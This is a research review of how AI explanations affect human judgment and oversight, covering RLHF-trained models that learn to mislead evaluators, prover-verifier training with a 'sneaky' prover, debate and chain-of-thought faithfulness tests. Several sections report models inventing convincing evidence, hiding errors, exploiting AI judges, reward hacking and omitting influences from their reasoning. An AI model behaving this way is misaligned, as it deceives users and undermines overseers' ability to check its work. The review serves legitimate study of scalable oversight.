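Deceptive explanations for false headlines were less convincing when their logic was faulty. When the stated reason wouldn't support the verdict even if true, people's belief was about 0.35 points lower. There was no significant effect for true headlines. Readers can notice this flaw, like Theta's contradictions, without knowing the facts.

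### Explanations people like

Developers often judge explanations by how clear and coherent they are. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations that do well on such measures also help with practical tasks. In earlier work, their method's explanations had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for quality. These explanations described a program's forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. In the new experiments, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 read the explanations in place of people, so the results only hint at how people would respond.

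In one task, the models had to estimate how far off a forecast was. They also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

| The model saw | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The right explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| An explanation of a different week's forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. The right explanation raised confidence, but not significantly more than an explanation about the wrong week did. Explanations also showed no clear benefit in three other tasks, including predicting how a forecast would change if its inputs did.

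In the last task, explanations made unreliable forecasts harder to spot. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the program's inputs, for example by making a household's recent winter use look unusually low, and asked the models whether the forecast was reliable. The models spotted 30 percent of the unreliable forecasts without an explanation and only 15 percent with one. The explanations described what had driven the forecast as if nothing were odd, so even a faithful explanation can be falsely reassuring when the inputs are bad.

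People also like explanations that don't help them, such as the empty ones in the pension experiment. In the experiment with exam problems, participants said that 83 percent of the one-sided explanations and 57 percent of the chains of thought had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. But a second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered, so they were not accounts of R1's reasoning.

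When people find a chain of thought unhelpful, that may be a useful sign that the answer is wrong. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted 87 percent of answers when they found the chain of thought helpful, but only 36 percent when they found it unhelpful. Their judgments were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (67 percent, compared with 56 percent). Most of the answers with unhelpful chains of thought were wrong, perhaps because the reasoning was harder to follow on questions that were difficult for R1.

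The layout of an explanation can mislead in the same way. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, including plain steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. The researchers inserted one miscalculation or false premise into some of the texts and asked people to find it. People preferred the plans and smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors in the plain steps. With the formats they preferred, they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often, and they often reported high trust but little willingness to check.

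Other features of a conversation can cause overreliance. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the AI first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Its recommendation followed those preferences but sometimes failed to meet a stated requirement, such as the one-week deadline.

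People who had answered the questions spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including flawed ones. They were also more likely to accept a flaw in a part of the recommendation that a question had covered, perhaps because they assumed the AI had dealt with it. They felt better understood, but their general trust in the AI was no higher, so a survey of trust would have missed the change in behaviour.

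### When explanations help

Lim and colleagues cite two conditions from earlier research for explanations to be useful. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people verify only when it takes little enough effort. Theta's explanation about Brazil met both conditions, since anyone could compare the two populations. Most of the exam explanations met neither, because checking a page of physics takes time and knowledge that the participants lacked.

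An explanation can also help when the reader has information the model lacks. Suppose a model's output recommends that a factory replace a pump because its pressure reading has been low since Tuesday. An engineer who knows that a colleague fitted a new pressure sensor on Tuesday would suspect the sensor first. Without that explanation, the engineer might have replaced the pump.

Most of these experiments gave explanations little chance to help in this way. Participants in the persuasion experiment were given the same facts as GPT-4o, and those in the study of length and confidence knew too little to correct the models. An experienced doctor or engineer might therefore benefit more than these participants. But in the headline experiment, people who said they knew more about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a deceptive explanation.

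The exam experiment gives some idea of which readers benefit. Before seeing each answer, participants said how familiar they were with the problem. The table shows how often their judgments were correct.

| Participant's view of the problem | Answer only | One-sided | Chain of thought | Summary | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know it" | 80.0% | 76.9% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 64.0% |
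| Did not know how to solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did best with no explanation, and the arguments on both sides may have led some of them to abandon a correct judgment. One-sided and two-sided explanations helped most when people thought they could solve the problem with more time, as one would expect if explanations save effort for readers who can nearly check the answer themselves. The summaries don't fit this pattern, since they helped the least knowledgeable readers more. Splitting 25 people's judgments three ways also leaves small groups, especially in the top row, so a larger experiment is needed to confirm the pattern.

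## What makes an explanation easier to check?

An explanation is easy to check if it lets readers tell whether the answer is right. Training models to win people's approval can make wrong answers more convincing and so harder to catch. Neater wording rarely helps. Researchers have had more success by adding outside information, training models against a checker, or having a second model argue the other side, but they have tested some of these methods only on AI readers.

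### Measuring error verifiability

Zhu, Truong and colleagues call this property error verifiability in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026). The share of answers a reader judges correctly is a poor measure of it, because a reader who accepts every answer scores well when the model is usually right.

Zhu and colleagues therefore sort answers into four groups. The answer is either right or wrong, and a reader who saw it without the justification either accepted or rejected it. Their balanced score is the average of readers' accuracy in the four groups once they have the justification:

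$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4)$$

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Group | The answer is | Without the justification, the reader | Accuracy with the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Accepted it | 0.40 |
| 2 | Wrong | Rejected it | 0.80 |
| 3 | Right | Rejected it | 0.70 |
| 4 | Right | Accepted it | 0.95 |

The score is about 0.71. A reader who accepts everything gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.5 no matter how often the model is right. A justification that never changes the reader's mind also scores 0.5, because the reader keeps every earlier judgment, right or wrong (0, 1, 0 and 1). To score above 0.5, a justification has to correct more bad judgments than it causes, with each group counting equally.

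Zhu and colleagues asked 19 university students to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers with a justification and eight without, and had at most four minutes for each. They were right 83.6 percent of the time without justifications and 80.9 percent with them. That difference is about four judgments out of 152 in each condition, which is too small to show that the justifications did harm, but there was no sign that they helped.

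The students had passed a mathematics test to take part and could often judge the answers on their own. Three small AI models that had to answer without reasoning first gained much more from seeing the justification. Their average accuracy rose from 55.0 percent to 84.8 percent. A justification may therefore help most when it provides reasoning the reader couldn't have done.

The rest of the study used these AI models as readers. Their agreement with the students was moderate (about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so their scores are only a rough guide to how people would do.

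More accurate models did not produce justifications that were easier to check. The table shows results for four of the seven models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Model | Answers that were right | Accuracy on wrong answers the reader had accepted | Accuracy on wrong answers the reader had rejected | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.4% | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
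| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

When AI readers had already rejected one of DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers, reading the model's justification led them to accept it about three-quarters of the time. But DeepSeek-V3 was wrong on only 4 percent of the 200 questions, so this result comes from few distinct mistakes, and those may be the hardest to catch. Accuracy and checkability don't always conflict. On the competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick got 90 percent right and had the highest balanced score of the seven models, 0.83.

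### Training on approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and reward the first model for outputs that the second predicts people will rate highly. If people sometimes approve of convincing mistakes, this training can reward the model for making its mistakes more convincing.

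*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in this kind of reading could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases.

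For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two rewards, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general ratings of chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because the students also relied mostly on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
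|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance.

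Before training, the reading model often made its errors easy to spot, for instance by starting to defend one answer and ending with the other. After training, it argued consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. The programming model's wrong programs became more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so the students couldn't follow the logic and had to rely on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set, compared with 58.3 percent for the original model's program.

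The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. The reward seems to have been the problem, because a model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for being correct misled people far less often when it was wrong. However, the models were small and are now old, and people given more than a few minutes might have caught more of the mistakes.

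Zhu and colleagues have since found a similar pattern in newer models. They compared two open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, before and after preference training, which makes a model more likely to write the kind of response that raters preferred. For each model, they used four sets of questions, each with two groups of wrong answers, which gave 16 cases in total. In 14 of them, AI readers judged the wrong answers less accurately after the training. For one group of Tulu's wrong answers to arithmetic problems, the AI readers' accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.60.

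AI readers also became better at recognising right answers, so the balanced score fell only on the arithmetic problems and rose on the other three sets. Readers had become more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, as people do when they see a justification. The models also got more questions right after training, so their remaining mistakes may have been on harder questions. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

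### Adding what the justification lacks

Zhu and colleagues also tried to make justifications easier to check by rewriting them without changing the answer. They turned them into numbered steps, made them more formal or simplified them. On arithmetic problems, each kind of rewrite lowered the balanced score for all three models tested. The effects elsewhere were small and mixed. People may respond differently to layout, since participants in an earlier experiment found errors more easily in plain steps than in the formats they preferred.

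Adding doubt to the wording didn't help much either. The researchers ranked answers by the model's own confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure. This usually worked no better than making every answer sound unsure, which suggests that the model's confidence was a poor guide to which answers were likely to be wrong.

Two other methods gave consistent gains, each with one kind of question. The first, reflect-and-rephrase, works on mathematics:

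1. A model compares the justification with other responses to the same question and notes where they disagree.
2. It rewrites the justification to point out the doubtful steps, but keeps the final answer.

Suppose a justification multiplies a price by 12 months, while most of the other responses multiply it by 11 because the first month is free. The rewritten version would mark the 12 as uncertain. Rewriting justifications this way raised the balanced score by 0.024 to 0.083, depending on the model and the set of problems. The method needs no answer key, but it can't help if the other responses all make the same mistake.

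On factual questions, reflect-and-rephrase gave no consistent benefit and sometimes did harm. The researchers suspect that a factual justification is a series of separate claims, and a model that doesn't know whether they are true can't learn much by comparing them. Their second method, oracle-rephrase, therefore uses a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a fact-checker. One model lists the claims in the justification, Sonnet labels each as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and the first model adds a visible note beside each claim that failed. This raised the score by between 0.026 and 0.086.

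Someone with access to a stronger model could ask it the original question instead, but the notes are still useful when the reader has to make the decision, because they show which claim to look up. The method works only as well as its fact-checker. The gains for both methods were measured with AI readers, and the study did not test whether the rewritten justifications help people.

### Training against a checker

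Rewriting happens after a model has produced its answer. Prover-verifier training aims to make the model write checkable solutions in the first place. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used a large model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family as the prover, which solves problems, and a much smaller one as the verifier, which judges the solutions. Developers had used roughly a thousand times more computing power to train the prover than the verifier. The training works as follows:

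1. The prover writes several solutions to each of many school mathematics problems with known answers. Some of the solutions are wrong.
2. The researchers train the verifier to tell the right solutions from the wrong ones.
3. They train the prover in two roles, which they set in its prompt. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.
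4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and go back to step 2.

In the version that worked best, the prover's reward depends on how the verifier's rating of a solution compares with the average rating for that problem and role. If the rating is 0.6 above average, a prover in the helpful role gets +0.6 for a correct solution and −0.6 for a wrong one, and a prover in the sneaky role gets the reverse. Any solution rated at or below average gets −1, so the prover has to convince the verifier in both roles.

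The sneaky prover keeps the verifier from learning to trust any solution that looks tidy. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives the example of a word problem in which Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as she is. Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that five times nine is 36. By the third, it used the wrong multiplier for Shawna's age but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, which made the error harder to spot.

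Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. They first tested a prover rewarded only for correct answers. As training went on, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging solutions from a less heavily trained prover. So rewarding correctness alone can also make a model's work harder to check, even if it doesn't teach the model to argue for wrong answers.

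Over the rounds of prover-verifier training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the model was better at mathematics, and people judged its solutions about as well as they had before the training. In a pilot study, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes over the rounds. This suggests that solutions that fool the small verifier also fool people, but the researchers warn that the pilot had design flaws.

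When the researchers rewarded the model for explanations that were easy to check as well as correct, its accuracy rose only about half as much as when they rewarded correctness alone. They call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a final accuracy of 60 percent with both rewards and 80 percent with correctness alone.

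The training also needs problems with known answers and a verifier of a suitable size. A verifier that was much too small made training unstable, and one as large as the prover left the solutions hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues tried the method only on school mathematics, so it may not work as well for legal or medical justifications.

Kim and Lee try to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They first train a solver only to get the right answer. They then train a translator to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the final answer. On school arithmetic, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translated solutions 56.9 percent. A single prover trained in nearly the original way was right 22.3 percent of the time.

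That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the single prover had no space to reason before it wrote its proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have lowered its accuracy. They found the translations shorter and better organised, but didn't test them on people. A translation is a post-hoc explanation by a different model, so although it may help a reader check the answer, it needn't reflect how the solver reached that answer.

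Another approach is to keep using the verifier after training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most prover-verifier work uses the verifier only as a training tool. It contrasts this work with the Self-Proving Models of Amit and colleagues, in which a fixed verifier queries the model about each answer. People specify this verifier in advance, and it must reject false answers no matter who or what presents them. As with a proof checker, someone must be able to write down exactly what counts as a valid answer.

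### Written critiques

Unlike a justification, which argues for an answer, a critique points out what might be wrong with it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) trained models to describe flaws in summaries. People who saw these critiques found flaws much more often than people who didn't. Larger models were better at criticising their own work, and increasing model size improved critiques more than summaries.

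A critique saves the reader from searching the whole text. For example, a reader told that a summary gives the wrong year for a merger can look for the year in the original article. But finding more flaws doesn't necessarily make the reader's judgment more accurate. A model used to write critiques may report flaws in sound work, and a reader who trusts every critique would reject good summaries along with bad ones.

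### Debate

Debate gives the reader objections to both sides. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, each can attack the other's case, and a human or AI judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending one. In the two-sided explanations of exam answers, by contrast, a single model wrote both cases.

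Experimenters usually compare debate with a single adviser, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half of these judges held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of those views. The debaters and the adviser were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference material, and the judges could question them over three rounds.

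*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser. The study collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, and each participant saw only one debate. By design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject.

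| Subject | What judges saw | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Less familiar science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Less familiar science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved people's judgments in both studies, but a single adviser didn't. When an adviser argued for a false answer to judges who had started out right, only 49 percent of them in Rahman and colleagues' study kept the right answer. Debate helps such judges because someone also argues for the right answer. Judges with mainstream views switched from right to wrong in 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of sessions with an adviser. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over the adviser was small and could have been due to chance.

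The larger gain in the second study is less impressive than it looks, partly because the debate group started lower than the adviser group. Judges also chose between only two statements, so 57.6 percent accuracy is not far above guessing. Carro and colleagues asked some judges about a related question that the debate hadn't covered. They present the rise in accuracy from 50.6 to 58.4 percent as a sign that the benefit carries over, but it was not statistically significant. Their best result came from combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

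AI judges benefited much less reliably. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed a case, a lone judge with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. Developers can't assume that debate will work as well if they replace human judges with cheaper AI ones.

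Earlier results were also mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates about a text didn't help judges who couldn't read all of it in the first experiments. In later ones, debate did better than a single adviser if the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, since they could quote it. When debaters had no such advantage, judges often did just as well answering on their own. Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

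Researchers have also begun to train models through debate, using the judge's verdict as the reward. Like training on human approval, this can reward a model for persuading the judge rather than for being right. Wells and colleagues found in 2026 that debate training made a model more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit weaknesses in the AI judge. Kenton and colleagues had a better result the same year. Models trained through debate did less reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task properly) than models trained in the usual way on an AI's feedback.

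### Linking claims to evidence

Critiques and debates show the reader where to look, but the reader still has to find the evidence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that finds it automatically for questions about scientific papers. The tool splits the papers and the AI's answer into separate claims, then matches the claims in the answer to those in the papers. A researcher who clicks on a claim in the answer sees the matching claim and evidence from the paper. The tool also marks unsupported claims in the answer and lists claims in the papers that the answer left out.

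Suppose an answer includes the sentence "A Mars base would hold 50 people and cost less than the alternatives." An ordinary citation might link the whole sentence to one paper. PaperTrail could show that the paper supports the number of people but not the cost comparison.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA, who each edited two AI-written texts about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one text and a version with ordinary source links for the other.

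| Measure | Source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the AI's draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail made people trust the AI less, but they left just as much of its text unchanged. People who trusted the AI more also kept more of its text when they had source links, but not when they used PaperTrail. More than half of the participants complained about the time limit of about 20 minutes, and many found the system slow or cluttered. One said the time pressure made them depend on the AI more than they otherwise would have.

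The earlier experiment on sources had a similar problem because most participants never opened a link. PaperTrail makes each check more precise but gives readers more to check. Its designers would probably need to show the few unsupported claims first and hide the rest until a reader asks for them.

The tool can also make mistakes. In tests on two collections of scientific text, its method for finding claims found 62 percent of the claims on the reference list for one collection and 88 percent for the other. If it misses a claim in a paper, a sound answer could look unsupported.

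The researchers measured how many words people changed, not whether the changes were right, so the experiment can't show whether PaperTrail helped people correct errors. Someone who fixed only a false cost estimate would have counted as relying on the AI almost completely.

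## Do a model's explanations of its own answers predict what it will do?

A reader can check a justification against a source or a rival argument, but a self-explanation is harder to check because the cause of a model's answer lies inside the model. Researchers therefore test self-explanations against the model's behaviour. They have found that these explanations often leave out things that influenced the model, but still help other models predict its answers to similar questions. In an experiment with people, explanations improved readers' predictions only slightly but made the readers much more confident.

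### Why faithfulness doesn't show in the text

An unfaithful explanation can read just like a faithful one, as when the hospital's model cited chest pain and cholesterol but relied on age. A chain of thought has the same problem. The model writes it before the answer, but *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that this doesn't make the reasoning the cause of the answer. The paper's test cuts the chain of thought off partway and has the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after two sentences as after all ten, the other eight probably didn't affect it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the same researchers also inserted mistakes into the reasoning, and that how much the reasoning influenced the answer varied substantially between tasks. Cutting the reasoning short can't settle whether an explanation is faithful, because even reasoning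 that had no effect on the answer may describe the answer's causes correctly.

### Planted hints

Researchers can learn more by adding an influence to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young, they gave models prompts that contained, for example, an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the position of the answer followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their chains of thought.

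*CRoS* (2026) uses a recent version of the test:

1. The researchers ask questions without a hint and keep those that the model answers correctly.
2. They ask the same questions again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. The score is the share of these cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence.

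A model's score is the percentage of its switched answers for which it acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found scores of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young later tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions with the same six kinds of hint. Their scores ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did.

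The newer scores are higher, but the increase may partly reflect how researchers ran and scored the tests. Young's score for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost double the earlier figure for the same model. Researchers use software to classify whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint, and three ways of doing this gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A single score for a model is therefore a poor guide to how it will report other influences.

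Readers may also miss an acknowledgement because of where it appears. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which hints had influenced one of 12 open models. In 55.4 percent of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its visible answer, and in another 11.8 percent it did so in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have seen no acknowledgement in about two thirds of the cases.

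*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a hint that the answer is B might prompt a model to look for reasons to choose B, and those reasons might then lead it to choose B. The chain of thought would describe those reasons but leave out the hint. This is a fair point about the word "faithful", but an overseer would still want to know that the hint had changed the answer.

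The test is also becoming harder to use, because it counts only answers that change in response to hints, and newer models change their answers less often. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted that it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

### Reversed questions

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". In each pair, the correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other.

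In one pair of questions, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat. The model said no, reasoning that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have said yes, but it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and said no again. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, so a reader would need to see both to notice the problem. Across 200 attempts at each question, the model answered no to the first 99 percent of the time and to the second 63 percent of the time.

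Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.5 percent. The rate was 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it could reason at length before answering.

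Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did very well on this test, although it had acknowledged only a quarter of the planted hints. Both results can be true because the hint test covers only answers that a hint changed, while this test covers every pair, including the many that a model gets right.

The contradictions might instead arise because rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because they could partly detect the model's lean towards yes or no in its activations before it began reasoning. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

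### Predicting the model's next answer

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measures what a reader gains from an explanation, whereas the tests so far check for failures. Its measure, counterfactual simulatability, is how well an explanation lets people infer the model's answers to altered versions of the question. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model then says that penguins can't fly, its explanation has misled the reader about the model.

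A true explanation can mislead readers about a model's other answers. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it gave the opposite answer.

Chen and colleagues measured precision, the share of altered questions on which the answer a reader inferred from the explanation matched the model's. They left out questions that the explanation had no bearing on. Precision was between 77 and 84 percent for yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get about half right. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (about 0.01), so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make its behaviour easier to predict.

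Precision has a weakness, though. A reader who knows the model's first answer could often guess the next one without any explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure how much the explanation adds. If $A_0$ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and $A_1$ the share with it, then

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, it adds 9 of a possible 30 points, so the normalised gain is 9/30, or 0.30. A gain of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it made no difference overall, and a negative gain means it made predictions worse. The gain of 0.30 here could come from correcting 9 errors in 100 predictions, or from correcting 14 and causing 5.

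Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, income, employment, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Most pairs came from real records, and the two records in a pair differed in at most two facts, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Five language models predicted how each tested model would answer the second question. They always saw its answer to the first question, and made one prediction with its explanation of that answer and one without.

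| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

All 18 models had gains between 11 and 37 percent. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, bigger models weren't reliably better. Gemma 3 4B, which is much smaller than the leading commercial models, had the highest gain.

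No explanation could have brought the gain to 100 percent, because the target models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that the highest possible gain for Qwen 3 32B was 78 percent, while the actual gain was 36 percent. Inconsistent answers therefore explain less than half of the gap between 36 and 100 percent.

The last column of the table shows cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The researchers call these explanations "highly misleading", which is a little too strong because the column includes any cases in which the predictors would have been wrong anyway.

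### A principle that didn't hold

The average gain was 6 percent on moral dilemmas, compared with 43 percent on diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices made predictions worse, with a gain of −30 percent.

In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue ahead into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue ahead, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people, even if they are crossing illegally.

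Mayne and colleagues then swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing. Anyone who believed the explanation would have expected GPT-5.2 to continue ahead again, but it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. In both versions, the models' choices killed the men and spared the women, and neither explanation gave sex as a reason. The principle the models gave therefore did not decide these cases, though one dilemma can't establish that they generally favour women.

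Sensitive characteristics did not explain most of the misleading cases. In the questions about income, highly misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. The models seem to have struggled to describe how they weighed the main facts, which is less troubling than hiding a prejudice. Such explanations would still mislead a loan officer who wanted to know how much an applicant's job had counted.

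### Do people predict better too?

The predictors in that study were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested people. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers altered the questions in seven ways.

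| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A word such as "all" became "some" | 82% | 84% |
| The question included an extra fact | 76% | 82% |
| A related term replaced the key term | 76% | 80% |
| The question reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 wrote a related question | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote a related question | 46% | 47% |
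| Llama 3.3 wrote a related question | 58% | 58% |
| **All questions** | **61.4%** | **63.4%** |

The overall improvement is a normalised gain of about 5 percent, well below the gains for AI predictors. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. People also saw the question again on their second attempt, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. As in the experiments on justifications, readers' confidence was a poor measure of how much the text had helped them.

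The volunteers' notes suggest that people did well when the explanation stated a rule that also covered the new question, but had trouble when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One person read that mail carriers' work was less dangerous than some other jobs, and wrongly inferred how the model would judge police officers.

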